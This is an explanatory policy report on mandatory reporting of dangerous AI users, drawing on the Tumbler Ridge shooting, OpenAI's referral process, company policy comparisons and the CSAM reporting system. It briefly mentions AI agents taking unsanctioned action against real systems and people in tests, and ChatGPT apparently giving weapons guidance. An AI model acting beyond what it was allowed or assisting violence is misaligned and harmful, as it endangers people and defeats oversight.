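# Should AI companies have to report dangerous users? Lessons from existing mandatory reporting laws

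## Why are AI companies being asked to report their users?

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell an authority about a person or an event, whether or not the authority has asked. Banks, clinicians and online services have had such duties for decades. AI providers are the companies that run AI systems such as chatbots and can see or store what their users write. They mostly have no duty to report a user who they fear may hurt someone.

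Governments began considering that gap in February 2026. On February 10, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent conversations, and had considered alerting the police but had not.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system at OpenAI flagged the account, and human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether the case called for a referral. A referral is when an AI provider chooses, without a government request, to pass a user's conversation to the authorities. Escalation is the whole path from software to reviewers and sometimes on to outsiders. OpenAI banned the account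 but made no referral. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which its rules required for a referral.

The letter does not mention that staff disagreed. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting. Some of the employees saw a potential for real violence and urged the company to contact the police, Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, a post for the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC.

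It is hard to judge from outside how alarming the messages were, because so far the public knows them mainly through the press. OpenAI said it had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. One of the lawsuits against the company describes the flag as "gun violence activity and planning", according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), but OpenAI said it had not found credible planning. A federal judge in California has ordered that the conversations be released on 8 December 2026, except for the exchanges on weapons and explosives, as The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

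Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but O'Leary conceded that the company discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar was publicly named as the attacker.

Published death tolls differ, mostly because they cover different groups of people. Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant (a teacher, according to OPB) at the local secondary school, and then herself. Nine people died, including the shooter. Six of the eight victims died at the school, and six were children (the five students and the half-brother). Around two dozen others were injured.

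OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, after the shooting. Ministers called the company's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February. The next day Justice Minister Sean Fraser said that if OpenAI did not change its practices quickly, "the government's going to be making changes" (Osman, 2026, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*). On 26 February O’Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible and would refer the same account today. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised to the town in April for the failure to alert the authorities, in a letter that Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) quotes.

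Nobody can say whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. Officers had already been to the home several times on mental-health calls, and Van Rootselaar had been involuntarily hospitalised more than once. Police had also seized firearms from the household, and their lawful owner, who was not Van Rootselaar, had petitioned to get them back. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab doubts that a reporting duty is the right lesson, because the professionals closest to the case already knew a great deal, while OpenAI had only the chats. But the same facts could also support a reporting duty, since conversations about gun violence might have meant more to officers who knew about the guns and the hospital stays than to a company that knew of neither. Which inference is better depends on what the police would have done with the tip, and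 there is no evidence on that.

The case for a duty rests more on who gets to decide than on this counterfactual. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called it unacceptable for companies to decide alone whether to report. Giansante argues that banks and health professionals do not choose their own reporting standards, and that a company that sets its own and faces no consequences for getting it wrong will tend to do nothing. Diab replies that the comparison fails because an AI provider would have to predict violence from fragments of language, a task that health professionals struggle with even when they know the patient's history and access to weapons. Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, worries about how far the principle would extend, since technology companies also carry people's emails, text messages and stored documents. Geist would let companies decide whether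 to report, but would make them publish their standards for going to the police and yearly totals of disclosures. Both Geist and Giansante complain that, before the shooting, outsiders had little means of learning what OpenAI's reporting standard was or of holding the company to it.

### What American law permits

OpenAI is an American company, so it matters whether American law allowed it to call the police. The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law from 1986, covers electronic communication services, such as email and social media, and remote computing services, such as cloud storage. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* explains that neither kind of service may knowingly disclose the communications it stores unless an exception applies.

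The exception relevant to violent users is 18 U.S.C. § 2702(b)(8). According to the text on FindLaw, a provider may disclose communications to a governmental entity if it believes in good faith that someone is in "danger of death or serious physical injury" and that the emergency requires disclosure without delay. It may disclose only communications relating to the emergency. The exception doesn't require disclosure, so a provider that sees the danger and doesn't report it does not violate the Act.

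Congress loosened the wording in 2002. The older version, which appears in the amendment notes to Justia's *2002 US Code* (2002), applied when a provider "reasonably believes" there is an emergency involving "immediate danger". The statute now requires good faith instead of reasonable belief and no longer includes the word "immediate", although the emergency must still be one that cannot wait. OpenAI's own rule in 2025 required the harm to be imminent, so on paper it was somewhat stricter than the statute.

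Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. For more than twenty years, courts have treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though the recipient is a machine, and search queries as the contents of such communications. A prompt typed into a chatbot looks much like these. Pfefferkorn also points to a warrant application for OpenAI's records in which a Homeland Security agent cited the Act, but grants that the agent may have reused a template. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, also concludes that the Act probably applies to providers such as OpenAI.

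However, in a ruling on the Tumbler Ridge chat logs on 3 December 2026, a California judge found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT, The Canadian Press reported. The dispute was over keeping documents sealed, and OpenAI bore the burden of persuasion, so the finding does not establish that the Act doesn't apply.

If the Act covers chatbots, an AI provider can volunteer a conversation to the police only under an exception, and a law that required reports of dangers short of an emergency would have to add one. Congress has done this before, in § 2702(b)(6), which permits the reports of child sexual abuse material that a separate section requires. If the Act does not cover chatbots, providers may disclose conversations more freely, subject to other privacy laws and their own promises to users. The Act does not require them to report a threatening user in either case.

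### Has any government created a duty since?

AI companies apparently had no legal duty to report dangerous users in North America as of early December 2026. In May, Giansante found no clear legal framework in Canada. According to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*, Canada's Bill C-34, introduced in June, would require chatbot services to be open about their reporting thresholds, which is different from requiring them to report.

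Companion chatbots are systems that simulate an ongoing human relationship. Twelve American states had enacted laws on them by June 2026, and all twelve laws require operators to respond when a user talks of suicide or self-harm, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Only Connecticut and Rhode Island also require a response when a user talks of harming others, and in both states the message goes to the user. Connecticut's operators must detect expressions of imminent physical violence and refer the person to mental health resources, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). The Rhode Island General Assembly's *S 2195 Substitute A* (2026), a version of the bill from before its final amendment, provides for a notice pointing the user to crisis services, and for yearly statistics to the attorney general. Under provisions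 like these, someone who tells a companion chatbot about wanting to shoot a classmate gets a helpline number, and the operator does not have to tell the police.

China is an exception, though its rule is older and has a different aim. Article 14 of its 2023 interim measures on generative AI requires providers to report users they find engaging in illegal activity, a much broader trigger than danger to life.

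### Reports about users, reports about systems, and answers to the police

Public argument about AI and reporting often runs together three kinds of disclosure that have little in common.

A user report is a report that an AI provider initiates about a person, because of something that person wrote, so that someone can intervene. Referrals are user reports that a company makes by choice. A reporting duty would make some of them compulsory.

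An incident report concerns the AI system and what it did, so a company could file every incident report the law requires without mentioning a dangerous user. Such laws already exist in California and the EU. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models (defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations), attaches duties to "critical safety incidents". The EU's AI Act has its own scheme, based on different categories of harm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both. To illustrate the events at issue, it reports that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

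One conversation can raise concerns about both the user and the AI system. A user report would cover what Van Rootselaar typed. ChatGPT's answers raise a serious question about the system, because the sealed portion of the logs involves "tactical advice and operational guidance" on making weapons.

Official requests start with the authorities, such as an investigator who already has a crime or a suspect and wants the records. OpenAI's policy is to hand over conversation content only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent, whereas xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also mentions subpoenas and court orders, as Pfefferkorn notes. Regulators request material too. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting, and the company challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details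 of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Such requests could not have helped in June 2025, because no officer knew there was anything to ask for.

### The existing duties and the points on which they differ

Three established regimes serve as models in the debate over user reports. In the United States, an online service must report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) through the CyberTipline if it has actual knowledge of the material, meaning that it is aware of the facts and does not merely have the means to discover them. A bank that finds a transaction suspicious must file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. A clinician whose patient threatens another person may have a duty to take reasonable steps to protect that person. This duty to protect goes back to the California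 case Tarasoff and, by Lawfare's count, is mandatory in 29 states, permissive in 17 and absent in four.

Each reporting law defines who must know what before the duty to report begins, and whether anyone must search for that information. Each also sets a threshold for how serious, likely and imminent a harm must be before a report is required or allowed. Banks report on suspicion, while many clinicians need a serious threat against someone they can identify.

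Who receives the report also varies. A clinician may call the local police or the intended victim. Many companies report to NCMEC, a clearinghouse that sorts the reports and passes some to the police. This sorting, or triage, puts urgent and well-documented reports first, and it matters more as the volume grows.

A reporting law can also grant immunity, which stops people from suing or prosecuting a company for having made a report, and impose penalties for failing to report. Combining generous immunity with heavy penalties encourages defensive reporting, in which companies send in weak cases so that nobody can blame them for missing a real one.

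Those weak cases can harm the people named in them, so the last point of comparison is what protection those people get. A false report is usually an honest mistake about someone who posed no danger or had committed no offence. How often such mistakes happen depends partly on the reviewers' skill and partly on the base rate, which is how common the danger is among everyone being monitored. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and very few of them are planning a killing, so even a careful system could flag many more harmless people than dangerous ones.

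## How do AI companies decide today whether to contact the police?

Without a reporting duty, each AI provider sets its own rules for contacting the police and can change them at any time. The fullest public account of such rules from a large American company is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a notice dated 28 April, eleven weeks after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. It sets out four steps.

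### OpenAI's process, step by step

OpenAI first uses software to scan what users write and how they behave. The software includes classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material. These tools flag an account or a conversation but do not determine what it means.

Next, a trained reviewer reads the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI includes this step because software can detect worrying signals without identifying the user's intent. A thriller writer and a person planning an attack may type similar sentences. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation of the company's rules, or escalate the case for closer investigation. If OpenAI bans a user, it also tries to close their other accounts,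 and the user can appeal.

The third step is an in-depth investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a "limited subset" of cases with signs of serious real-world harm. Investigators assess the overall risk using what the company calls structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI has not published the criteria, although at this step it decides which users to report and which only to ban. Criteria that gave most weight to whether a user had access to guns would pick out different people from criteria that gave most weight to whether the user had named a victim.

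Finally, OpenAI notifies law enforcement if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most bans for violence don't lead to a referral, because OpenAI can decide that a user broke its rules without concluding that they pose such a risk. This is how it could ban the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025 without telling the police.

OpenAI handles users who may harm themselves differently. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing the privacy of ChatGPT conversations. It may alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* also describes a feature that lets adults nominate a friend or relative whom the company may notify.

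The April notice does not specify who makes the final decision to call the police. The employees whom management overruled in the Tumbler Ridge case had seen signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others", according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI later published almost the same test, so the wording of a threshold may matter less than who applies it and how cautious they are.

It also matters whether anyone reads the conversation in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes "a tiny group" that must search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. OpenAI called the reviewers "a small team" in August 2025. Neither description gives a headcount, and OpenAI's two safety notices do not give the usual wait between a flag and human review. A backlog would undermine a process designed for imminent danger, even if the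 reviewers have good judgment.

### How OpenAI's wording has changed

OpenAI set out its policy in *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post of 26 August 2025 that was mostly about users in mental distress. Under this policy, if reviewers find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company "may refer it to law enforcement". At that point the public complaint was about too much reporting. Al-Sibai, writing in Futurism, complained that OpenAI had buried the announcement in the middle of the post, and reported that people were furious to learn that the company was scanning their chats and might call the police.

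By 26 February 2026, when O'Leary wrote to Canada's AI minister, the complaint had reversed. The old test referred to "planning", which suggests that reviewers had been looking for something like a plan in the text. Under the new criteria, they can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means or timing of an attack. OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months" before the letter, so the revision apparently began before the shooting. O'Leary did not say whether the company had gone back over the accounts it had banned under the old test.

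O'Leary also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodic checks on the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. The second promise deserves more attention than it has had. Human reviewers see only the conversations that the software flags, so loosening the test for referring cases to the police has no effect on the rest.

The April notice changed "may refer" to "we notify", which reads as a commitment rather than an option. It also changed "serious physical harm" to "harm", at least in the sentence about referrals. OpenAI kept the word "imminent" alongside the new flexibility about target, means and timing, but it is hard to see how a reviewer can tell that violence is imminent when the user has given no hint of when it will happen. OpenAI says there may still be a "potential risk of imminent and credible violence" in such cases. In practice, this probably lets reviewers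 act on their overall impression of a user. That is defensible, because attackers do not always announce a date, but it makes the published standard a poor guide to which conversations will be reported to the police.

OpenAI's post of 30 October 2026 mostly added milder measures and did not announce another change to the referral test. According to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end the chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this keeps happening. These measures let the company respond to a worrying user without banning them or calling the police. The post also included OpenAI's first quarterly count of referrals.

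### What six companies tell their users

OpenAI is unusual in explaining its process at all. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI to find when each company would report a user without being asked. The documents, collected in October 2026, were privacy policies, terms of use, safety notices and policies on government requests.

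The researchers start from a theory of privacy called contextual integrity, which holds that information remains subject to the norms of the setting where someone shared it. On this view, passing a chatbot conversation to a reviewer, then to the police and perhaps to a court, requires a new justification at each step. To decide what counts as a justification, the researchers borrowed from American rules that already allow people to break a confidence to prevent harm: the health privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists.

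This gave them eight criteria:

1. The danger is to life or physical safety.
2. The harm is imminent.
3. Someone could identify the person, place or group at risk.
4. A human decides, on the basis of facts in the conversation, and the company has published which kinds of fact count.
5. The report goes to a suitable recipient, so that self-harm cases do not go to the police.
6. The company hands over only the information needed.
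7. The state separately controls any use of the conversation to punish the user.
8. Users know the rules in advance and learn of a referral once the danger has passed.

Some criteria are stricter than others. The harm must always be serious, for example, but a company can waive the requirements of imminence and an identifiable target under a narrow exception that it has published beforehand. The researchers allow this exception because someone might reveal concrete preparations, such as obtaining a weapon, without naming a victim or a date.

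Three of the study's authors evaluated six companies. They left out the seventh criterion, which applies to governments, and split the eighth into notice before and notice after, which left eight judgments per company. All three evaluators agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments (85%), and a two-to-one majority settled the rest. They disagreed about how much information a company hands over, how serious the danger must be and how well the company explains itself in advance. The agreement is fairly high, but the evaluators were co-authors working from the same guidelines, so it is evidence that the guidelines are usable, not that the criteria are the right ones.

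The table summarises what Cheon and colleagues found on the four points most relevant to the decision to call the police. It follows their main reading, in which a provision specifically about referrals overrides a general one about sharing data.

| Company | Grounds for a referral or disclosure | Only if imminent? | Does a human decide? | Stated recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Credible risk of harm to others; planned violence | Yes | Yes | Law enforcement |
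| Meta | Seven situations, including emergencies, fraud prevention and protecting property | No | Not stated | Law enforcement, government authorities and others |
| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No | Not stated | Law enforcement |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | No | Not stated | Government, law enforcement and others |
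| xAI | Protecting rights, property or anyone's personal safety | No | Not stated | None |
| Google | Protecting the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | No | Not stated | None |

OpenAI does best in almost every column. It was the only company to describe the whole process from detection to referral, and the only one to limit law enforcement referrals to threats to other people. But it did not disclose which facts lead it to refer a case.

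The other five companies give themselves wide discretion. Meta may contact law enforcement based on its own assessment, but its documents don't specify who makes that assessment. Its terms allow automated or human review of conversations. Microsoft is the only company to promise any restraint in what it hands over. Its question-and-answer page refers to "limited information", but its privacy statement covers the content of customers' emails and stored files. Anthropic reserves "sole discretion" and may report information that includes a user's inputs and Claude's outputs. It mentions imminent physical harm or death, but in a policy about answering government requests. Users cannot tell from xAI's or Google's wording whether an unprompted disclosure would go to the police or to someone else.

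None of the six companies requires an identifiable target to report a user, and none promises to tell users that it has reported them, though five have a policy of notifying users when a government asks for their data.

A company may be more careful in practice than its policies require. For instance, Anthropic's policies do not commit it to human review, but its staff reviewed a Florida woman's messages to Claude before the company contacted the authorities in September 2026. The study cannot show how often this happens, or whether companies that publish narrow rules follow them.

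OpenAI's good marks also depend on which of its documents governs. Its safety notice suggests that it reports only planned violence against others. But its privacy policy, which the company updated after publishing the notice, still allows it to share personal information with governments to protect rights and property and in connection with violations of law. The privacy policy does not include the flexible criteria from the letter to Canada. Microsoft's question-and-answer page and privacy statement have a similar mismatch.

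No company explained which kind of document takes priority. Cheon and colleagues let the specific provisions prevail, and had to redo seven judgments because the evaluators had first assumed that the companies meant to keep their broader powers. If the broad provisions prevail, none of the six companies has limited its referrals. A company could remove the doubt with one sentence in its privacy policy saying that referrals follow the safety notice. The researchers suspect that companies prefer to keep their discretion, partly to cover unforeseen dangers and partly to avoid liability.

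### A referral that ended in a guilty plea

Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida, began confiding in ChatGPT in March 2026 after a six-month relationship ended. He wrote that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and that if he could not have her, no one could (The Asia Business Daily, *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*). He described waiting for her in the car park of a sports facility and shooting her and then himself if she turned him down (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*). He also claimed to have bought several guns, though his lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to court documents cited in *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (EFE, via CNN Chile).

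Zhou had specified a target, a means and a date, so even OpenAI's stricter 2025 test would probably have covered him.

凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting, describes what happened next. In May, federal agents gave the Palm Beach County sheriff's office two months of Zhou's messages, which by then included threats against the woman's family. A deputy who read them thought they showed rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. Officers went to check on the woman, who was 21. She had kept screenshots, and told them that Zhou was jealous and controlling, that she had been too afraid to end the relationship in person, and that he had been harassing her ever since, partly from phone numbers generated by apps.

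Police arrested Zhou that month. Prosecutors charged him with three felonies (aggravated stalking, written threats to kill, and unlawful use of a communications device), which together carried up to 25 years in prison. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to all three in exchange for eight years' probation, including, according to 박, two years with electronic monitoring. The court withheld adjudication, so he has no felony conviction on his record despite the plea.

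The referral did some good, since it sent officers to a frightened woman's door. It also led them to screenshots of what Zhou had sent to another person, so prosecutors did not have to rely entirely on what he had typed into ChatGPT. Many referrals will have no such evidence to support them.

If Zhou made his end-of-month threat in March, as the reports indicate, the date had passed before the sheriff's office received the messages in May. The published accounts do not give the date of OpenAI's tip, so the delay may have been at OpenAI, the FBI or both. The deputy received Zhou's messages without ChatGPT's replies and could not see whether the chatbot had calmed him down or encouraged him.

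### More than 200 referrals in three months

In its October post, OpenAI reported making "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September 2026, or a little more than two a day. The company did not disclose which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a specific person, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many users or conversations they came from (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). There is also no figure for an earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria have led to more referrals. The post also omits the number of accounts banned or paused (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

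The most important omissions are two error rates. The first is the share of referred people who posed no danger, which OpenAI could estimate only if the police told the company what they found. The second is the share of dangerous users whom reviewers saw but decided not to report, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge account. Measuring that would require following up people OpenAI never referred. Both rates would be hard to measure, and OpenAI may not know either. Until it does, 200 referrals could come from a careful system, an overcautious one or one that misses most dangerous users.

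OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to two news stories in support. One concerns a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach that appears to be Zhou's. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man was released on 13 August after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that investigators got his messages without ChatGPT's answers. The Florida deputy noted a similar omission.

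Both stories are serious, but neither referral seems to be among the 200. The count starts in July, but police arrested Zhou in May, and 54 days before 13 August is 20 June. OpenAI also chose the examples, so they don't show what a typical case looks like.

Better data may come in early 2027, when OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, covering the second half of 2026. It plans to release a new edition every six months. OpenAI has promised to explain how it detects and responds to violence, and to include anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that it has not committed to publishing any particular statistic, such as referrals by country.

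OpenAI already publishes more regular figures on its other dealings with the authorities. Between January and June 2026, governments sent it 28 emergency requests for user data, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, far fewer than the referrals it made voluntarily in the following three months. In the same half-year it sent 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, or roughly 300 for every referral over violence, if the two quarterly rates are comparable.

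## How does reporting of child sexual abuse material work?

American law has required online services to report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) since 1998. The duty is now in section 2258A of the federal criminal code, and section 2258B protects companies that comply. OpenAI already submits CyberTipline reports under this system, so AI providers have a way to tell the authorities about one kind of dangerous user.

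Suppose someone uploads an abuse image to an online storage service, and investigators have seen the same image before.

### From a match to a police desk

Software at the storage company converts the photograph into a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, and compares it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. The company doesn't need to hold the images themselves to do this. A cryptographic hash such as MD5 matches only if two files are identical, so it misses a resized copy. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a Stanford study of the reporting system (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024), explains that a perceptual hash such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA also catches compressed or altered copies, but occasionally matches two different pictures.

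Hash matching takes little effort because an analyst has already decided that a picture shows a child and is sexual, and software applies that decision to every later copy. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts look at a file at least three times before adding it to the list that it shares with companies. By the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. Copies are common, and only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies reported that year were unique.

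Hash matching is accurate by the standards of content moderation, but it makes mistakes. Some people interviewed by Grossman and colleagues doubted the quality of certain hash lists. One company turned on PhotoDNA and within 90 minutes had enough matches, many of them false, to occupy its small team of moderators for eight months. Hashing also cannot find images that nobody has catalogued. To find those, a company needs a classifier or a human reviewer, and either can mistake an innocent picture for abuse. Google, for example, reported a father over medical photographs of his son.

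The *CyberTipline Modernization Act of 2018* requires a provider, such as the storage company, to report "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation of the laws against this material. The company does not have to prove a crime or search for one. A provider is an electronic communication service or a remote computing service. The Stored Communications Act uses the same two categories, and it is unsettled under both laws whether they include chatbots, although several AI companies already send reports.

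The duty covers apparent violations, which in practice means things that have already happened. If the facts suggest only that a violation "may be planned or imminent", the 2018 Act allows but does not require the provider to report them. Congress kept that distinction when it next amended the section in 2024. This makes the CyberTipline an awkward model for a duty to report future violence, because Congress left such warnings to the company's discretion even for crimes against children.

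The storage company must give NCMEC its own contact details and report the facts. Almost everything else that would help an investigator is optional, so a company can comply fully with a report that is of no use to anyone. Congress left it to the "sole discretion of the provider" whether to include the user's identity, an internet address or other clue to location, the image, and related content. NCMEC's technical instructions, which Grossman and colleagues quote, describe every data field as voluntary except the type of incident and its date and time. In *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (2026), Shehan told a Senate subcommittee on NCMEC's behalf that the law does not require companies to submit timely, substantive or consistent information.

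A conscientious company can submit a much better report by using the form's triage fields, which *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) lists. It can mark a report as high priority or as a case of sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), and can label a file as a possible meme, as viral or as AI-generated. It can also grade the severity of an image by the age of the child and the kind of act.

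Analysts at NCMEC, a private nonprofit with mostly public funding, then identify the type of exploitation, look for signs that a child needs urgent help and try to establish a location, according to NCMEC's *The CyberTipline* (2026). They can rank reports but cannot discard any, because the law requires NCMEC to make each one available to at least one law enforcement agency.

If the upload came from the United States, the report will probably go to one of 61 regional Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces. An officer there reads it, decides whether it describes a crime and works out who has jurisdiction, which may take several subpoenas. The task force then investigates the case, passes it to a local police department or drops it. A full investigation usually requires a search warrant for the rest of the user's account.

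This can happen very fast. Shehan testified that in February 2026 NCMEC received a report with images of the abuse of an infant boy that looked newly made. Its staff used data embedded in the files to find a likely address in Louisiana, and state investigators identified the child and arrested the offender within five hours of hearing from NCMEC. Investigators usually take longer to reach a report, so the law requires the company to preserve what it reported. The required period used to be 90 days, and officers often reached a case after the company had deleted the evidence.

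### Fines and immunity

The *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (REPORT Act, 2024) extended the preservation period to a year. It also added child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children to the crimes that companies must report, and raised the maximum fines for knowingly and wilfully failing to report.

| | Before the REPORT Act | Now, under 100 million monthly users | Now, 100 million or more |
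|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | $150,000 | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Later failures | $300,000 | $850,000 | $1,000,000 |

These fines are small for the largest companies, though fines for repeated failures would add up. A platform employee who spoke to the Stanford researchers cited both public backlash and fines as risks.

A company that reports a user faces little legal risk from that person. Section 2258B bars civil claims and criminal charges over a provider's reporting and preservation of this material. The provider loses that protection if it engages in intentional misconduct, acts with actual malice, recklessly disregards a substantial risk of physical injury, or acts for an unrelated purpose, but not if it is merely negligent. The immunities Congress created in 2024 for NCMEC's contractors and for victims who report images of themselves do not cover negligent conduct. On paper,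 a platform that negligently reports an innocent customer therefore has stronger protection than a victim who is negligent in reporting their own abuse.

Companies can be fined for failing to report and have immunity when they do report, so they have good reason to report when in doubt. Grossman and colleagues give the example of an explicit picture of a 22-year-old who could pass for 17. A company faces no consequences for reporting such a picture if the person is an adult, but it may have broken the law if it doesn't report and the person turns out to be 17. An employee at a platform that had recently begun reporting told the researchers that over-reporting seemed best, and asked whether that was right.

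### How many reports, and how many are usable

The CyberTipline received 1.1 million reports in 2014, 21.8 million in 2020 and 36.2 million in 2023, according to Grossman and colleagues. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024. NCMEC warned that this did not mean less harm, and pointed to changes in how platforms behave and to a new "bundling" feature, according to the advocacy group Fight the New Drug. Bundling lets a company combine what would have been many separate reports of the same viral content. The 2025 total was 21.3 million, almost the same as in 2020, but the two figures are not fully comparable because one report in 2025 could cover what would have been many in 2020.

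NCMEC's *Data Insights* cautions that these totals do not measure how much abuse there is. They depend heavily on which companies look for the material. In 2023, Facebook and Instagram sent more than 80% of all platform reports, while Apple sent 267 and Telegram sent none. In 2025, just over 300 companies sent any reports, and five of them accounted for more than three quarters of the total. About 77% of the reports involved users outside the United States, 9% were domestic, and the rest had no known origin.

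NCMEC sorts reports by whether the police could act on them. It calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information, usually details of the user, the imagery and a possible location. This is different from an AI provider's referral, which is a decision to go to the police. NCMEC labels a report "informational" if the company supplied too little information, or if the image is viral and many people have already reported it. For 2022, NCMEC put the actionable share at only 49%. For 2025, it gives 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports, which add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, and it does not explain the discrepancy. The actionable share for 2025 is above 80% with either total.

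Some of this large increase probably reflects better reports, but bundling viral images would raise the share of actionable reports even if companies wrote no better ones, because those images made up a large part of the reports classed as informational. In more than 10% of the reports from companies in 2025, NCMEC still could not tell where the offence had taken place. An "actionable" report gives an officer only a place to start. NCMEC escalated about 53,000 reports in 2025, or roughly one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

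The REPORT Act shows how much a new legal duty can increase reporting. Platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, when these were voluntary, and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year in which they were compulsory. Reports of online enticement more than doubled in a year, to 1.4 million. Shehan thinks the trafficking figures now give a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had been under-reporting. That is plausible, but companies facing new fines would also report more doubtful cases, and it's impossible to tell from the count alone how much each effect contributed. The number of trafficked children the police found because of the extra reports would be better evidence.

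### The surge in AI-related reports

NCMEC began counting reports connected with generative AI in 2023. It counted 4,700 that year, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*. Taken at face value, that is a more than twentyfold increase from 2024 to 2025.

Most of the increase came from Amazon AI Services, which sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after detecting possible abuse images in its AI training data. None of these reports contained information that could lead the police to an offender or a victim. Reports from scanning training data probably can't avoid this problem, because a file may have been shared many times before the company finds it, and the company may have no user to name. Removing such files is still worthwhile, even though the reports gave the police nothing to investigate.

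NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down the remainder:

- More than 145,000 reports concerned users who used AI tools on an abuse file, for instance to alter it, without a text prompt.
- More than 133,000 had some connection with AI but did not give enough information to show what it was.
- More than 30,000 concerned users who uploaded an image and typed prompts in an attempt to generate abuse material.
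- More than 12,000 concerned other material in training data.
- More than 7,000 concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse material.
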